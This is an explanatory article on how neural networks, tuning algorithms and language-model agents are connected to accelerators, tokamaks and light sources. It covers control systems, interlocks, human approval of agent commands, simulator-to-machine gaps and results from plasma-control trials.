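# AI control of real instruments in experimental physics

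## How physics machines are run and where AI takes part

People operate the machines in large physics experiments through computers. An operator in a control room can change a number on a screen to raise the current in a magnet some distance away. That instruction is already a message between computers, so software can send it too. Laboratories have now connected neural networks, search algorithms and language models to accelerators, fusion machines, X-ray stations, microscopes and laser benches, and some of these programs change the settings of equipment while it runs.

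### The machines and the people who run them

A particle accelerator uses electric fields to speed up charged particles, such as electrons or protons, and magnets to steer and focus them into a narrow beam. The beam may pass once through a straight machine (a linear accelerator) or travel around a ring. A storage ring keeps the beam circulating, often for hours. Some rings collide two beams, while others are light sources, in which electrons give off ultraviolet light and X-rays as magnets bend their path. Experimental stations around the ring, called beamlines, direct this light at samples.

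The Advanced Light Source (ALS) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California supplies more than 40 beamlines. According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026), when its beam is interrupted, dozens of experiments typically lose at least 30 minutes, and potentially several hours, at once.

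A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma, a gas of charged particles, for fusion research. The plasma changes constantly, and *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), about work on a tokamak in San Diego, describes real-time feedback as essential to reaching and holding the most useful operating conditions. Nearly every tokamak's control software calculates the plasma's shape and boundary in real time.

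Zimoch (2024) points out in *Accelerator controls* that the groups working on one machine have partly contradictory demands. Operators keep the machine running. They often have a technical background without being scientists, and they want simple screens and reliable alarms. Accelerator physicists want access to nearly every function of the hardware to try new methods, and specialists in vacuum, magnets or radio-frequency equipment want the same for their own systems. Visiting scientists, called users, come for scheduled beam time. Tokamak teams work in pulses. They program the target for the plasma, run the pulse, and study the result before the next one.

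### The path of one command

The computers and software that connect these people to the equipment make up the control system. Many laboratories use EPICS, an open-source control system that Los Alamos and Argonne National Laboratories began in 1989. According to Zimoch, its users include the SLAC laboratory in California, Diamond Light Source in Britain and the ITER tokamak in France.

The basic unit of EPICS is the process variable, or PV. Teaching slides from HZB (2024), the Helmholtz centre in Berlin, define a PV as a named piece of data associated with the machine, and give the example of a beam's horizontal position at one monitor, with a value of −0.323 mm. Some PVs can only be read, while others accept a new value. Permission to change a PV is called write access. The ALS has more than 230,000 PVs. *Controls Abstraction Towards Accelerator Physics* (King, Brynes and colleagues, 2025)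 reports that the three linear accelerators at SLAC have millions between them.

A quadrupole is a magnet that focuses a beam much as a lens focuses light. One quadrupole may have tens of PVs, for switching it on and off, for its settings and for its readings. To strengthen the magnet, an operator types in a new current, called the setpoint. A program sends the setpoint over the network to an input/output controller, a computer with a hardware connection to the equipment. At KEKB, a Japanese collider, a single serial line ran from the controller to each magnet power supply (KEK, 2012).

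The power supply has its own small control loop. In lecture slides on CERN's power converters, King (2014) describes how a sensor measures the current and a processor samples the measurement at a fixed interval, then adjusts the voltage to bring the current to the requested value. The measured value then returns by the same route and appears on the operator's screen as the readback.

Setpoint and readback rarely agree exactly. CATAP, the Python package that King and colleagues built to connect scientists' programs to EPICS, stores a tolerance for each device and alerts the user when the noise exceeds it. It can also store a time limit and raise an error when an operation takes too long, which signals a possible fault. A good readback shows only that the magnet has the right current. To check whether the beam improved, the operator needs beam position monitors, screens and loss detectors further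 along.

A feedback loop compares a reading with a target and sends the next correction. In Zimoch's earliest example, the physicist Donald Kerst did this by hand in 1940, tuning his first betatron, an early electron accelerator, by watching the instruments and turning the knobs. Electronics and software now run most loops, at speeds that depend on where the logic sits. Programmable chips in the hardware take microseconds, industrial controllers take a few milliseconds, and an ordinary PC may handle only about ten readings a second. The EPICS documentation lists default periods for regular processing that range from a tenth of a second to ten seconds. Zimoch advises developers to put the logic as close to the hardware as possible, because every network layer adds delay and another connection that can fail.

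She also calls the control system a "keyhole view" of the accelerator, because operators can see only what has been connected to it. AI software usually has even less information, because it has only the variables, images and documents that its developers supplied, whereas an operator can also telephone a colleague or walk over to a noisy pump.

### Protecting equipment and protecting people

An interlock is a mechanism, usually independent of the operating software, that blocks or stops an unsafe action. On CLARA, an electron accelerator at Daresbury Laboratory in England, some magnets have two interlocks in a chain, and both must clear before the power supply will switch on. A machine protection system is the set of interlocks that shuts a machine down before it damages itself. According to CERN's *Machine Interlocks*, such systems guard against the beam striking the equipment and against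 equipment malfunctions.

Accelerators need protection because their beams carry enough energy to damage them. *Introduction to Machine Protection* (Schmidt, 2016) puts the energy of one beam in CERN's Large Hadron Collider at 362 megajoules at its design settings. A release of more than one megajoule can cause significant damage, and a few hundred joules, less than the energy of a pistol bullet, can do limited damage to a sensitive part. Repairing a damaged superconducting element takes months, whereas replacing an ordinary magnet at CERN's older SPS accelerator generally took less than a day.

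The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) describes a proposed successor to the Large Hadron Collider, with a beam interlock system as the core of its machine protection. The interlock connects power supplies, beam loss monitors and other equipment to the beam dump, which takes the beam safely out of the ring. The design uses custom electronics, and some channels may have to react within microseconds. It also lets operators mask certain interlock channels while they set up the machine with a weak beam, so the level of protection depends partly on how the machine is running.

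A separate, higher-priority system protects people. Schmidt describes the main strategy as keeping everyone outside defined boundaries while the beam runs, with a personnel access system to enforce this and governing bodies usually regulating it. When those boundaries hold, a bad magnet setting threatens the equipment and the schedule far more than anyone's health. Even an interlock that works perfectly ends the run when it responds to a bad setting, and it does not respond to settings that are wrong but not dangerous.

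### Three places where AI enters

The fastest AI systems work inside a feedback loop. There, a learned controller, which is a trained neural network, turns sensor readings into commands at intervals of milliseconds or less. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes PACMAN, a framework that runs machine-learning models within the DIII-D tokamak's real-time control. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural-network method that works on top of a magnetic controller on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. That magnetic controller runs at 10 kHz, or one cycle every tenth of a millisecond.

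A controller of this kind receives a fixed set of measurements and can adjust only the coils or other devices that engineers have wired to its outputs. People choose the target, train and test the network, and decide when to switch it on. They cannot review its commands as it issues them, because a 10 kHz loop completes 2,500 cycles in the quarter of a second a person might take to react.

Tuning algorithms work more slowly and outside the loop. The program changes several settings, waits for the machine to settle, reads a score such as the share of particles that reach the end of the line, and chooses the next trial. In Bayesian optimisation, a common method, the program models how the settings affect the score and uses the model's predictions and their uncertainty to choose each new trial. Another is reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximise a numerical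 reward. Schmidt notes that the main magnets of a synchrotron change their fields over seconds, so a search with dozens of trials takes minutes.

Such an algorithm usually receives only the current settings, the score and perhaps a few other readings. It can change the settings on its list, within ranges that a person has fixed. The person also chooses the score. If the score is transmission alone, the search may worsen other properties of the beam. Some tuning software cannot change the machine's settings itself. CNews' *Физики научили ИИ настраивать пучок частиц в ускорителе* (2026) describes RLABC, a Russian program that has so far adjusted up to 37 magnet parameters in a computer model. Its developers intend it to suggest settings to an operator, who will make the final decision.

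A language-model agent works over minutes to hours. It is a large language model that plans a task and carries it out by calling software tools. For example, the Accelerator Assistant at the ALS turns a typed request into a plan and then into scripts that read and set PVs. The tools may search a logbook, fetch old data, run a scan or execute code that the model has written. Many developers connect these tools to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for finding and calling tools.

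An agent can draw on far more varied information than a controller or a tuning algorithm can, including manuals and images. Its tools determine what it can change. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) draws on experience at the Advanced Photon Source, a light source near Chicago. It recommends giving an agent one tool that acquires an image at a stated place, instead of separate commands for motors, shutter and detector. It also recommends an allowlist of the tools, devices and PVs that the agent may use, with everything else refused. A person still states the task and judges the result, and at some installations also checks the plan or approves each command.

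All three can run on one machine at once. An agent might start a tuning algorithm, which then chooses targets for a fast feedback loop. The slower system has authority over the individual commands even though it never issues them.

### Four questions about autonomy

Laboratories apply the word "autonomous" to very different arrangements. In *Toward a Fully Autonomous, AI-Native Particle Accelerator*, Tennant (2026) divides progress toward autonomy into three stages. In the AI-assisted stage, where he places current facilities, tools help operators, who remain in control. In the AI-augmented stage, people and AI operate the machine together. In the AI-autonomous stage, AI is the primary operator, and people supervise and set strategy.

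These stages suit a whole facility better than a single system, because they run together four things that can vary separately:

- who sets the goal;
- who makes the plan;
- who approves each write to the control system;
- who can stop it.

It makes little sense to ask whether a learned tokamak controller or the agent at the ALS is more autonomous, because people control different parts of the work in each case. The tokamak controller sends thousands of commands without a person approving each one, but it does not choose its goal. Hellert and colleagues describe the ALS agent as executing experiments "autonomously". It writes the plan and the code, but a person makes the request, and in the present configuration an operator must approve all write access.

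A further step is to let AI choose the research goal. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) reports a laboratory in which language-model agents generate and reject research questions, derive predictions and test them on quantum spins in diamond. The agents also assess one another's work and can halt or redirect an investigation. These checks apply to the science and do not replace a person or an interlock that can halt the equipment.

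The means of stopping a system also has to match its speed. A person can interrupt an agent between two steps of a plan, but only an automatic limit, set by a person beforehand, can act in time on a loop that runs thousands of times a second.

### Control, analysis and design

News reports often group control, analysis and design together. In control, the software's output changes the state of an instrument. Analysis turns measurements into results, and design proposes an apparatus that does not yet exist. *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined* (Leong, 2026) is about design, in which AI produces experimental layouts that, according to Leong, outperform those of human engineers. A poor layout wastes time during design or construction, but it cannot trip a running machine.

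Much of the work in Tennant's survey of AI in accelerators lies outside control. Besides tuning and feedback, the survey covers fast learned models that stand in for slow simulations, software that estimates quantities nobody has measured directly, prediction of equipment failures, and the design of new machines. Du and colleagues likewise list instrument control separately from data analysis, retrieval of facility knowledge, and access to supercomputers.

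A workable test for whether a program is controlling an instrument, rather than only analysing its data, is whether the program's output is written to the control system. Some cases are borderline. A program that analyses one scan and then starts the next does both, so an error in the analysis becomes an error in control. Tennant also cites reinforcement learning in the trigger of an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. A trigger selects which collisions to record, so the software affects which data are kept but not the beam.

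### What "accelerate" can mean

Claims that AI accelerates physics can refer to at least four gains, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The narrowest benefit is shorter preparation. At the ALS, Hellert and colleagues report that an agent cut the preparation for one measurement from several hours to a few minutes, while the measurement still took about an hour. EIN Presswire's *AI for Smarter, More Powerful, More Efficient Particle Accelerators* describes this as setting up the experiment 100 times faster. The total time falls by much less. If preparation took three hours and the measurement one, a hundredfold cut in preparation would reduce the total from four hours to a little over one, roughly a fourfold gain. Quicker preparation may not free any beam time, since people can write scripts before their slot begins.

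More useful beam time is a second gain. It comes from fewer faults, faster recovery and less time spent tuning. A third is better measurements from the same hour, for example because the beam is smaller or steadier. For a collider, a formula in Schmidt's lecture shows how running time and beam quality combine:

N = σ × ∫ L dt

Here N is the number of collision events of a given kind, σ (the cross-section) measures how likely that kind is, and L is the luminosity, which measures how intensely the beams collide. The integral adds up L over the time in which the beams collide and the experiment takes data. Software can raise N by lengthening that time or by raising L. A collider can need half an hour to a few hours between the end of one period of collisions and the start of the next, so shortening this gap could leave more time for taking data.

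The broadest claim for AI control is that it speeds up discovery. In the EIN Presswire text, Jean-Luc Vay, who leads a multi-laboratory project to extend the ALS work, speaks of "accelerating discoveries". Tennant proposes science output per unit of time as one measure of a future machine. Du and colleagues want agents to take over routine work so that scientists can attend to hypotheses and unexpected observations; their aim is not simply more measurements per hour. A count of scans might not show that benefit. A discovery also depends on the choice of question, on the analysis and on whether other groups can confirm the result. To show that AI control speeds up discovery, someone would have to compare the time from question to accepted result with and without it.

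## Tests in simulators and on recorded data

Developers usually train and test a new controller on a computer before connecting it to a machine, because machine time is scarce and a program that learns by trial and error gives bad commands at first. The DIII-D tokamak produces one short pulse of plasma, called a shot, roughly every ten minutes, according to The Ritz Herald's *AI Framework Predicts Hardware Shifts in DIII-D Fusion Tokamak*. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, trained a controller for that machine over a million steps of one millisecond each, or 1,000 seconds of plasma. At about four seconds of usable data per shot, the same training on the tokamak would have needed about 250 shots and more than 40 hours of uninterrupted operation. The project also went through several hundred preliminary training runs.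 In a simulator, each full run took about a day on one graphics processor.

A simulator calculates how the machine would respond to each command, so developers can train a controller in it. Recorded data shows only what happened under the commands that people gave at the time. Developers can use it to check whether a program classifies or predicts the data correctly and fast enough, but not to find out what the plasma or beam would have done under different commands.

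### Reinforcement learning, step by step

Reinforcement learning treats control as a series of repeated steps. Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, used it to control how fast the plasma in DIII-D rotates at each distance from its centre. Their controller acts every 20 milliseconds, and its parts illustrate the standard terms:

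- The state, s, is the condition of the plasma. No set of instruments measures all of it in real time, so the controller receives a partial set of readings, called an observation.
- The action, a, is the command. Here it sets the power and torque of the particle beams that heat and push the plasma, the gas flow, and the microwave heating.
- The reward, r, is a score for the result. Here it is minus the squared difference between the actual and target rotation, added up over 33 points, so a perfect match scores zero.
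- The policy, π, is the rule that turns an observation into an action. Here it is a neural network.

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

The sum runs over the steps of one practice run, from t = 0 to t = H − 1. E stands for the average over everything that varies by chance, such as the starting state. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, for example, a reward 100 steps away (here two seconds) counts for 37% of an immediate one. A policy can therefore accept a small loss now for a larger gain soon afterwards.

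The training program runs the policy, adds up the rewards, and adjusts the network to make the actions that led to higher totals more likely. It repeats this many thousands of times. Like the score in a tuning algorithm, the reward has to cover everything that matters. Sorokin and colleagues based the reward on the overall shape of the plasma and the position of one critical point on its edge. They gave more weight to whichever was further from its target, so that the policy could not improve one at the expense of the other.

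### Simulators, learned models and digital twins

Physics simulators calculate a machine's behaviour from equations. The most detailed can take days or months to predict what a plasma will do, according to SciTechDaily's *Princeton AI Tames Fusion Plasma Hotter Than the Sun*, so developers train controllers in simpler ones. Bao, Sonker and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion*, point out that even these are slow for reinforcement learning. The random commands a controller gives early in training make the equations harder to solve, and physicists must calibrate each simulator to a particular tokamak.

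TORAX, an open-source simulator from Google DeepMind, calculates how heat and particles move through a tokamak plasma. In October 2025, DeepMind and the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) announced that they would simulate the plasma of SPARC, a tokamak that CFS is building in Massachusetts, to work out how to control it. SiliconANGLE's *Google's DeepMind and CFS are building an AI plasma control system* (2025) reported the partnership. Energy Central's *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* adds that CFS would use TORAX before SPARC starts up in 2026 or 2027, and that DeepMind's tools might later help run the machine. In January 2026, SPARC still lacked some of its magnets, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Siemens, NVIDIA Will Develop Fusion Digital Twin*. Nobody can check the simulations of SPARC against measurements until it produces a plasma.

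A learned model replaces some or all of the equations with a neural network trained on past data. The network predicts the next state from the present state and a command, and the program feeds that prediction back in to obtain the one after, so small errors can build up over a simulated shot. Sonker and colleagues also warn of model exploitation, in which training finds commands that work only because the model is wrong about them. This is most likely in conditions that past operators rarely used, where there is little data.

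Offline reinforcement learning trains a control policy on recorded data alone. Some methods learn the policy directly from the recorded actions and results, and usually keep it close to what operators did. Others first learn a model of the instrument from the data, then train the policy in that model. Many of these model-based methods lower the reward wherever the model's predictions are uncertain.

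A digital twin is a simulator that is kept matched to a particular machine using data from that machine. The Ritz Herald describes a twin of the large magnet coils at DIII-D, which shift slightly from shot to shot. The twin's neural networks update as new data arrive, which cut prediction error by 80% compared with models that stayed fixed after training. At the Advanced Light Source, physicists are developing a twin of the injector, the part of the accelerator that supplies the ring. Measuring the injector's beam quality currently destroys the beam. According to EIN Presswire's *Accelerating Science with Digital Twins*, the twin would estimate the beam quality without interrupting users, and an AI agent could later use the estimate to tune the injector. CFS also plans a digital twin of SPARC but cannot match it to plasma data until the machine runs.

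### The simulator gap

The simulator gap is the difference between how a simulator and the real machine respond to the same command. Even a moderate gap can make a stable controller unstable. Suppose that a beam is off target by x, and that at each step the controller applies a correction of k times the error. If the machine responds with gain g, the correction moves the beam by kg times the error, and this much remains:

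x(t+1) = (1 − kg) x(t)

Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − kg, where k is the controller's gain and g is the instrument's. The error shrinks toward zero only if this factor is between −1 and 1. In a simulator with g = 1, a controller with k = 1.6 has a factor of −0.6. An error of 10 mm becomes −6, then 3.6, −2.2 and 1.3 mm, so the controller overshoots but settles. If the real instrument has g = 1.3, the factor is −1.08. The same error becomes −10.8, then 11.7, −12.6 and 13.6 mm, and keeps growing until an interlock or a physical limit stops it.

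A controller with k = 1 stays stable across the whole range of gains from 0.7 to 1.3:

| Controller | Factor at g = 0.7 | Factor at g = 1 | Factor at g = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1.6 | −0.12 | −0.6 | −1.08 |
| k = 1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

Developers try to find such a controller by randomised training, also called domain randomisation. They change the simulator's parameters between training runs, so a policy gets a high average reward only if it works under most of the variations. In the example, training over gains from 0.7 to 1.3 would show that k = 1.6 fails at any gain above 1.25.

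This protection covers only the range that the developers chose. At a true gain of 2.1, even k = 1 is unstable. A wider range also reduces performance. To remain stable up to a gain of 3, k must be below two-thirds, and if the gain is really 1, more than a third of the error remains after each step. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), about an earlier shape controller, notes that operators can use the randomised range to see where they can expect the controller to perform reliably.

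Controllers trained in simulation have worked on real tokamaks, including TCV and China's HL-3, despite differences between the simulators and the machines. The DIII-D studies give some figures for how much performance carries over.

### Plasma control learned from old shots

Sonker and colleagues simulated DIII-D with 25 neural networks trained on roughly 18,000 past shots, rather than with a physics simulator. Each network represented one plausible version of the machine. For each simulated practice shot, the team chose a network at random and added noise to the readings. They then compared 13 training methods on simulated versions of three old shots and picked the one whose policy followed the target rotation most closely.

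That policy ran on the tokamak in shot 203022. When the target rotation fell, the policy reduced the beam torque slightly and increased the gas flow sharply, and the rotation dropped. A steady offset from the target remained, whereas the policy had followed its targets closely in simulation. At one point the rotation near the centre jumped for reasons the team could not identify, and it later returned to its earlier level without any action by the controller.

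The researchers attributed much of the gap to the measurements. Their models had learned from smooth rotation profiles that software reconstructs after a shot, but on the machine the policy had to rely on noisier real-time estimates. An attempt to train a model on the noisy estimates had failed. The simulation also left out delays in the heating and gas systems, and some of those systems malfunctioned on the day of the test. The records span more than a decade of upgrades, and commands from an old shot no longer reproduce it. One shot is not enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

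Bao and colleagues built a benchmark, RL4F, on the same kind of model so that researchers could compare training methods under equal conditions. In each of its four tasks, a policy must make the plasma's rotation, density, temperature or pressure follow a target from the centre to the edge. After filtering, the data contain 5,882 shots and 945,828 time steps. The team set aside 300 shots for testing and ran each of 12 methods ten times on each test shot.

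The data are partly synthetic. For each shot, the program started from a real plasma state and replayed the real commands, but replaced the measured response with the model's prediction. The methods learned from these predictions, and the same model then scored their policies. A good score therefore shows that a policy can control the model. This setup may also favour methods that learn their own model, because these methods used the same type of network that generated the data.

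No method was best on all four tasks. RAMBO had the lowest average error on rotation, at 8.03, compared with 17.76 for a policy that imitated past commands, but it was the worst of the 12 methods on density and temperature. MOPO, which penalises uncertain predictions, came first on temperature and pressure and close to first on the other two. Bao and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning does substantially better than imitation on all four tasks. Their result tables support this only for the better methods. On density and on temperature, five of the 11 alternatives did worse than imitation.

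Rankings can also change from one simulated test to another. MOPO ranked 12th of 13 methods in the rotation test by Sonker and colleagues, but third of 12 in RL4F. The tests used different shots and training data, so both results may be right, but a laboratory could not safely choose a method from one test alone. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know whether their rankings would hold for other tokamaks. They call RL4F the first benchmark designed specifically for offline reinforcement learning in fusion, though *NeoRL-2* (2025), a general benchmark, had already included a fusion task.

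### A shape controller for missing sensors

The shape of a tokamak plasma depends on the currents in the surrounding coils. Normally, software reconstructs the plasma's boundary from magnetic sensors, and a conventional controller then adjusts the coil currents. The reconstruction becomes less accurate when sensors fail. Sorokin and colleagues trained a single network to convert sensor readings directly into commands for the coils' power supplies, even when some readings are missing.

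The team trained the controller in NSFsim, a physics simulator of DIII-D that includes its power supplies. They chose 120 diverse target shapes from more than 329,000 recorded ones, and the target changed at random every quarter of a second. In each practice run, each of the 114 magnetic sensors had a 30% chance of being blanked out. The team also randomised the sensor noise and varied the supply voltages by up to 50 volts.

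In simulation, with the 33 sensors that were out of use at DIII-D disabled, the network's average shape error was 4.1 cm, compared with 3.4 cm for a network trained for exactly that set of missing sensors. Training with only 10% of sensors blanked gave an average error of 5.4 cm. Training with 50% blanked gave 3.9 cm, but in some cases the plasma lost the required type of shape.

The controller ran on DIII-D in shots 205576 and 205580, where it commanded the power supplies directly. The team also tested it in a second, independent simulator, GSevolve, where they could run DIII-D's conventional controller on the same targets. The table gives the average shape error and, after the slash, the error in the position of the X-point, where the plasma's magnetic boundary crosses itself. All values are in centimetres.

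| Test | NSFsim, learned | GSevolve, learned | GSevolve, conventional | DIII-D, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot 205576, fixed shape | 4.02 / 1.03 | 4.50 / 2.76 | 1.87 / 1.04 | 3.41 / 6.91 |
| Shot 205580, before the X-point moved | 4.19 / 1.47 | 3.42 / 2.50 | 2.73 / 1.42 | 2.58 / 2.80 |
| Shot 205580, after the X-point moved | 5.59 / 2.08 | 3.73 / 2.63 | 2.65 / 2.76 | 3.16 / 4.15 |

The overall shape was closer to its target on the real machine than in either simulator, but the X-point was further off each time. In shot 205576, the X-point error was nearly seven times the NSFsim figure. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings may contain a constant offset, which the conventional reconstruction software corrects. If so, the randomised noise would have helped little, because noise that changes with every reading does not prepare a network for a constant offset.

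The conventional controller had the lower shape error in all three simulated comparisons. Engineers had tuned it for this operating point, and the learned controller's claimed advantage is that it tolerates missing sensors. No one has compared the two on the real machine with the same targets, so the experiment shows that the learned controller transfers from simulation to the real machine, but not that DIII-D would benefit from switching to it.

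### A fast chip on recorded plasma data

In October 2026, Brookhaven National Laboratory announced tests of an AI chip made from superconducting circuits, which carry current without resistance. It had built the chip with the start-up Great Sky, the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and DIII-D. According to ExecutiveGov, two of the three tasks were to sort anomalies and predict disruptions using recorded DIII-D measurements. Disruptions are sudden losses of plasma confinement that can damage a tokamak. The third task was to predict sawtooth instabilities, in which the temperature at the plasma's centre repeatedly collapses, using signals simulated in TORAX.

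The chip kept up with recorded data arriving at a million samples per second. Recordings suit a speed test because the data can arrive exactly as they would during a shot. The tests did not show whether the chip can control a tokamak, because none of the three tasks sent commands to one. The announcement also gives no accuracy figures for the predictions, and a paper is still in preparation.

The partners plan to demonstrate a version with a network ten times larger. ExecutiveGov puts the demonstration in early 2027, but the company's release, in Business News This Week's *Great Sky’s High-Speed AI Chips Analyze Fusion Plasmas*, gives December. Installation at DIII-D is due later in 2027.

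### Simulated tests for accelerators

Accelerator physicists have used simulators to test whether language models can tune a beam. In *Large language models for human-machine collaborative particle accelerator tuning through natural language*, Kaiser, Lauscher and Eichler (2025) gave 14 models a task from ARES, a small electron accelerator at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg. Each model had to choose settings for five magnets to give the beam a requested position and size on a screen. At each of 50 steps, it received the earlier settings and their results as text and replied with new settings. All these runs took place in a simulator called Cheetah.

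Each combination of model and prompt had nine runs. With the magnets left unadjusted, the beam missed its target by 1,967 micrometres on average. The best language model, GPT-4 Turbo, reduced this to 962 micrometres, while Bayesian optimisation reached 100. A neural network trained in advance for this task by reinforcement learning reached 16 micrometres, an error too small for the real screen to measure.

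Kaiser and colleagues counted a run as successful if the error fell by at least 40 micrometres, twice the screen's measurement accuracy. By that lenient standard, three of the 14 models succeeded in all nine runs with the best of four prompts. Of the 34 combinations of model and prompt tested, 16 met none of the success criteria. Some models failed because a stray comma made their replies unreadable to the program. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer ones could do. The established methods ran on a laptop, whereas the open models used four large graphics processors.

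Zhao, Brown and colleagues, in *Active Supervision for AGS Bunch-Merging with LLM-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the cost and delay by using the language model only during training. Their task comes from the Alternating Gradient Synchrotron (AGS) at Brookhaven, where operators merge several small bunches of protons into one by adjusting radio-frequency voltages and phases. The language model acts as a teacher. It receives the state of the beam, operators' know-how and the 100 best past merges, and it proposes six voltages. A much smaller network, the student, learns from the simulator's reward and also pays a penalty for departing from the teacher's proposals:

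L(θ) = L_RL(θ) + λ E‖A_T − A_θ‖²

Here L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, A_T and A_θ are the teacher's and student's voltages, and λ sets the teacher's weight in the loss. Only the student would run on the machine.

The student learned faster than a network trained from scratch. A student guided by an already trained network also started well, but that network had to be trained first. The researchers judged the merged bunch by its emittance, a measure of the particles' spread in position and momentum. The emittance fell from more than four times the theoretical minimum to 44% above it. The simulation covered the voltages but not the phases, which operators must also set, and tests against live machine data are still to come.

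*Brilliance* (Wan, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) describes a language-model agent that designs a simulated accelerator instead of tuning one. The agent writes and runs its own simulations and revises them when a design fails. From one request of about 120 words, it designed the magnet layout of an 810-metre storage ring with an emittance of 26.16 picometre-radians, below the limit of 30. An earlier version had reached 17.28, but simulated particles did not survive in it over a wide enough range, so the agent reworked the layout.

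The work took four hours on a personal computer, whereas the researchers estimate that it usually takes years. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's achievement, because the short request already specified much of the layout, and the result is an ideal ring without the magnet errors of a real one. A second ring design, with an emittance of 6.51, lost particles whose momentum was more than 0.1% above nominal. The researchers call that unworkable for a real light source, and further prompting did not fix it.

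Brilliance also analysed recorded measurements from the High Energy Photon Source in Beijing, which began operation in late 2025. The data showed how the beam's position at 574 monitors changed in response to 384 correcting magnets. The agent used the data to estimate errors in the ring's magnets and instruments, and its results closely matched an independent analysis by specialists. It saved the result as a corrected computer model but did not adjust the ring's magnets. Physicists would have to apply the corrections and measure again to find out whether the beam improves.

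## Learned controllers tested on fusion machines and at LIGO

Since 2022, physicists have used neural networks to control the plasma in several tokamaks and to control one of the mirror systems at LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory in the United States. Most of these networks learned in a simulator and then ran on the real machine without further training. They usually took over from a conventional controller partway through a run and kept control for between a fraction of a second and just over ten minutes.

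### Position and shape

The first of these trials to attract wide attention took place on TCV, the tokamak in Lausanne. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) gave one network control of all 19 of the machine's control coils. The network used about 90 magnetic measurements to set the coil voltages 10,000 times a second. Several conventional controllers first formed the plasma, each handling part of the task, such as the plasma's current or its vertical position. The network then took over from them and shaped the plasma. In one experiment it kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

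The reward had to cover many targets, including the plasma current and a series of points on the plasma's boundary. For each target, the team specified which errors were good and which were bad, and converted the error into a score between 0 and 1. They combined the scores so that the worst ones counted most. A simulated run ended early, with a penalty, if a coil current came too close to its limit or the plasma entered conditions that the simulator reproduced badly. This discouraged the network from learning commands that would work only in simulation.

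The learned controller was still less accurate than conventional feedback in some respects, and the plasma current tended to settle slightly off target. Each new task also required a long training run. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) revised the network and the training procedure to address both problems. In simulation, shape accuracy improved by up to 65%, and training for a new task took a third of the time or less. Further shots on TCV supported the simulated results.

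At HL-3 in Chengdu, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a controller in a model learned entirely from past shots, rather than in a physics simulator (*High-fidelity data-driven dynamics model for reinforcement learning-based magnetic control*). Much of the work went into limiting the errors that build up in such a model over a simulated shot. On the real machine, the controller issued coil commands 1,000 times a second and kept the plasma's current and boundary close to their targets for a fraction of a second. Without retraining, it also followed a new target for triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped the plasma's cross-section is.

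*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* reports a similar trial. The network computed commands directly from magnetic readings, as in the later trial with missing sensors. It reached its targets in the first shot without retuning and kept control through sudden changes in the plasma. The researchers concluded that the simulator had to reproduce the plasma's changing temperature and density as well as its magnetic field, because doing so strongly affected how well the network controlled the plasma.

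Vertical position needs the fastest response. A tall, narrow plasma confines heat better than a round one, but it is unstable. If it drifts up or down, the force that pushes it away grows with the distance, so without feedback a small displacement z₀ grows exponentially:

z(t) = z₀ e^(γt)

Here γ is the growth rate. At γ = 100 per second, for example, a drift of 1 mm grows to 1 cm in 23 milliseconds. Most tokamaks counter the drift with a PID controller, which sets the coil voltage from the present error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing.

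In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report replacing the PID controller on a compact machine run by the Chinese company ENN with a learned one. The network controlled the plasma's vertical position in more than ten shots. In seven that the researchers present as representative, the average error was typically 1 to 5 mm, about the same as with the PID controller, and the network drove the stabilising coil less hard.

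PID control on EXL-50U already holds plasmas that rest against a solid surface, called a limiter, to within millimetres. Plasmas shaped to send their exhaust into a separate chamber, called the divertor, commonly swing by about 5 cm. In an earlier series of 251 shots, 95 ended in a disruption, and loss of vertical control accounted for 77% of the causes. A better controller for this machine would have to reduce those swings and disruptions. Matching the PID controller's accuracy with less control effort is useful, but it does not show that the learned controller would reduce either.

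Xing and colleagues also added an integral term outside the network. It sums the remaining error over time and keeps increasing the correction until the error disappears. In simulation, the term made the controller more tolerant of differences between the model and the machine. An integral term is a standard way to remove a steady offset, such as the one that remained when Sonker and colleagues controlled plasma rotation on DIII-D.

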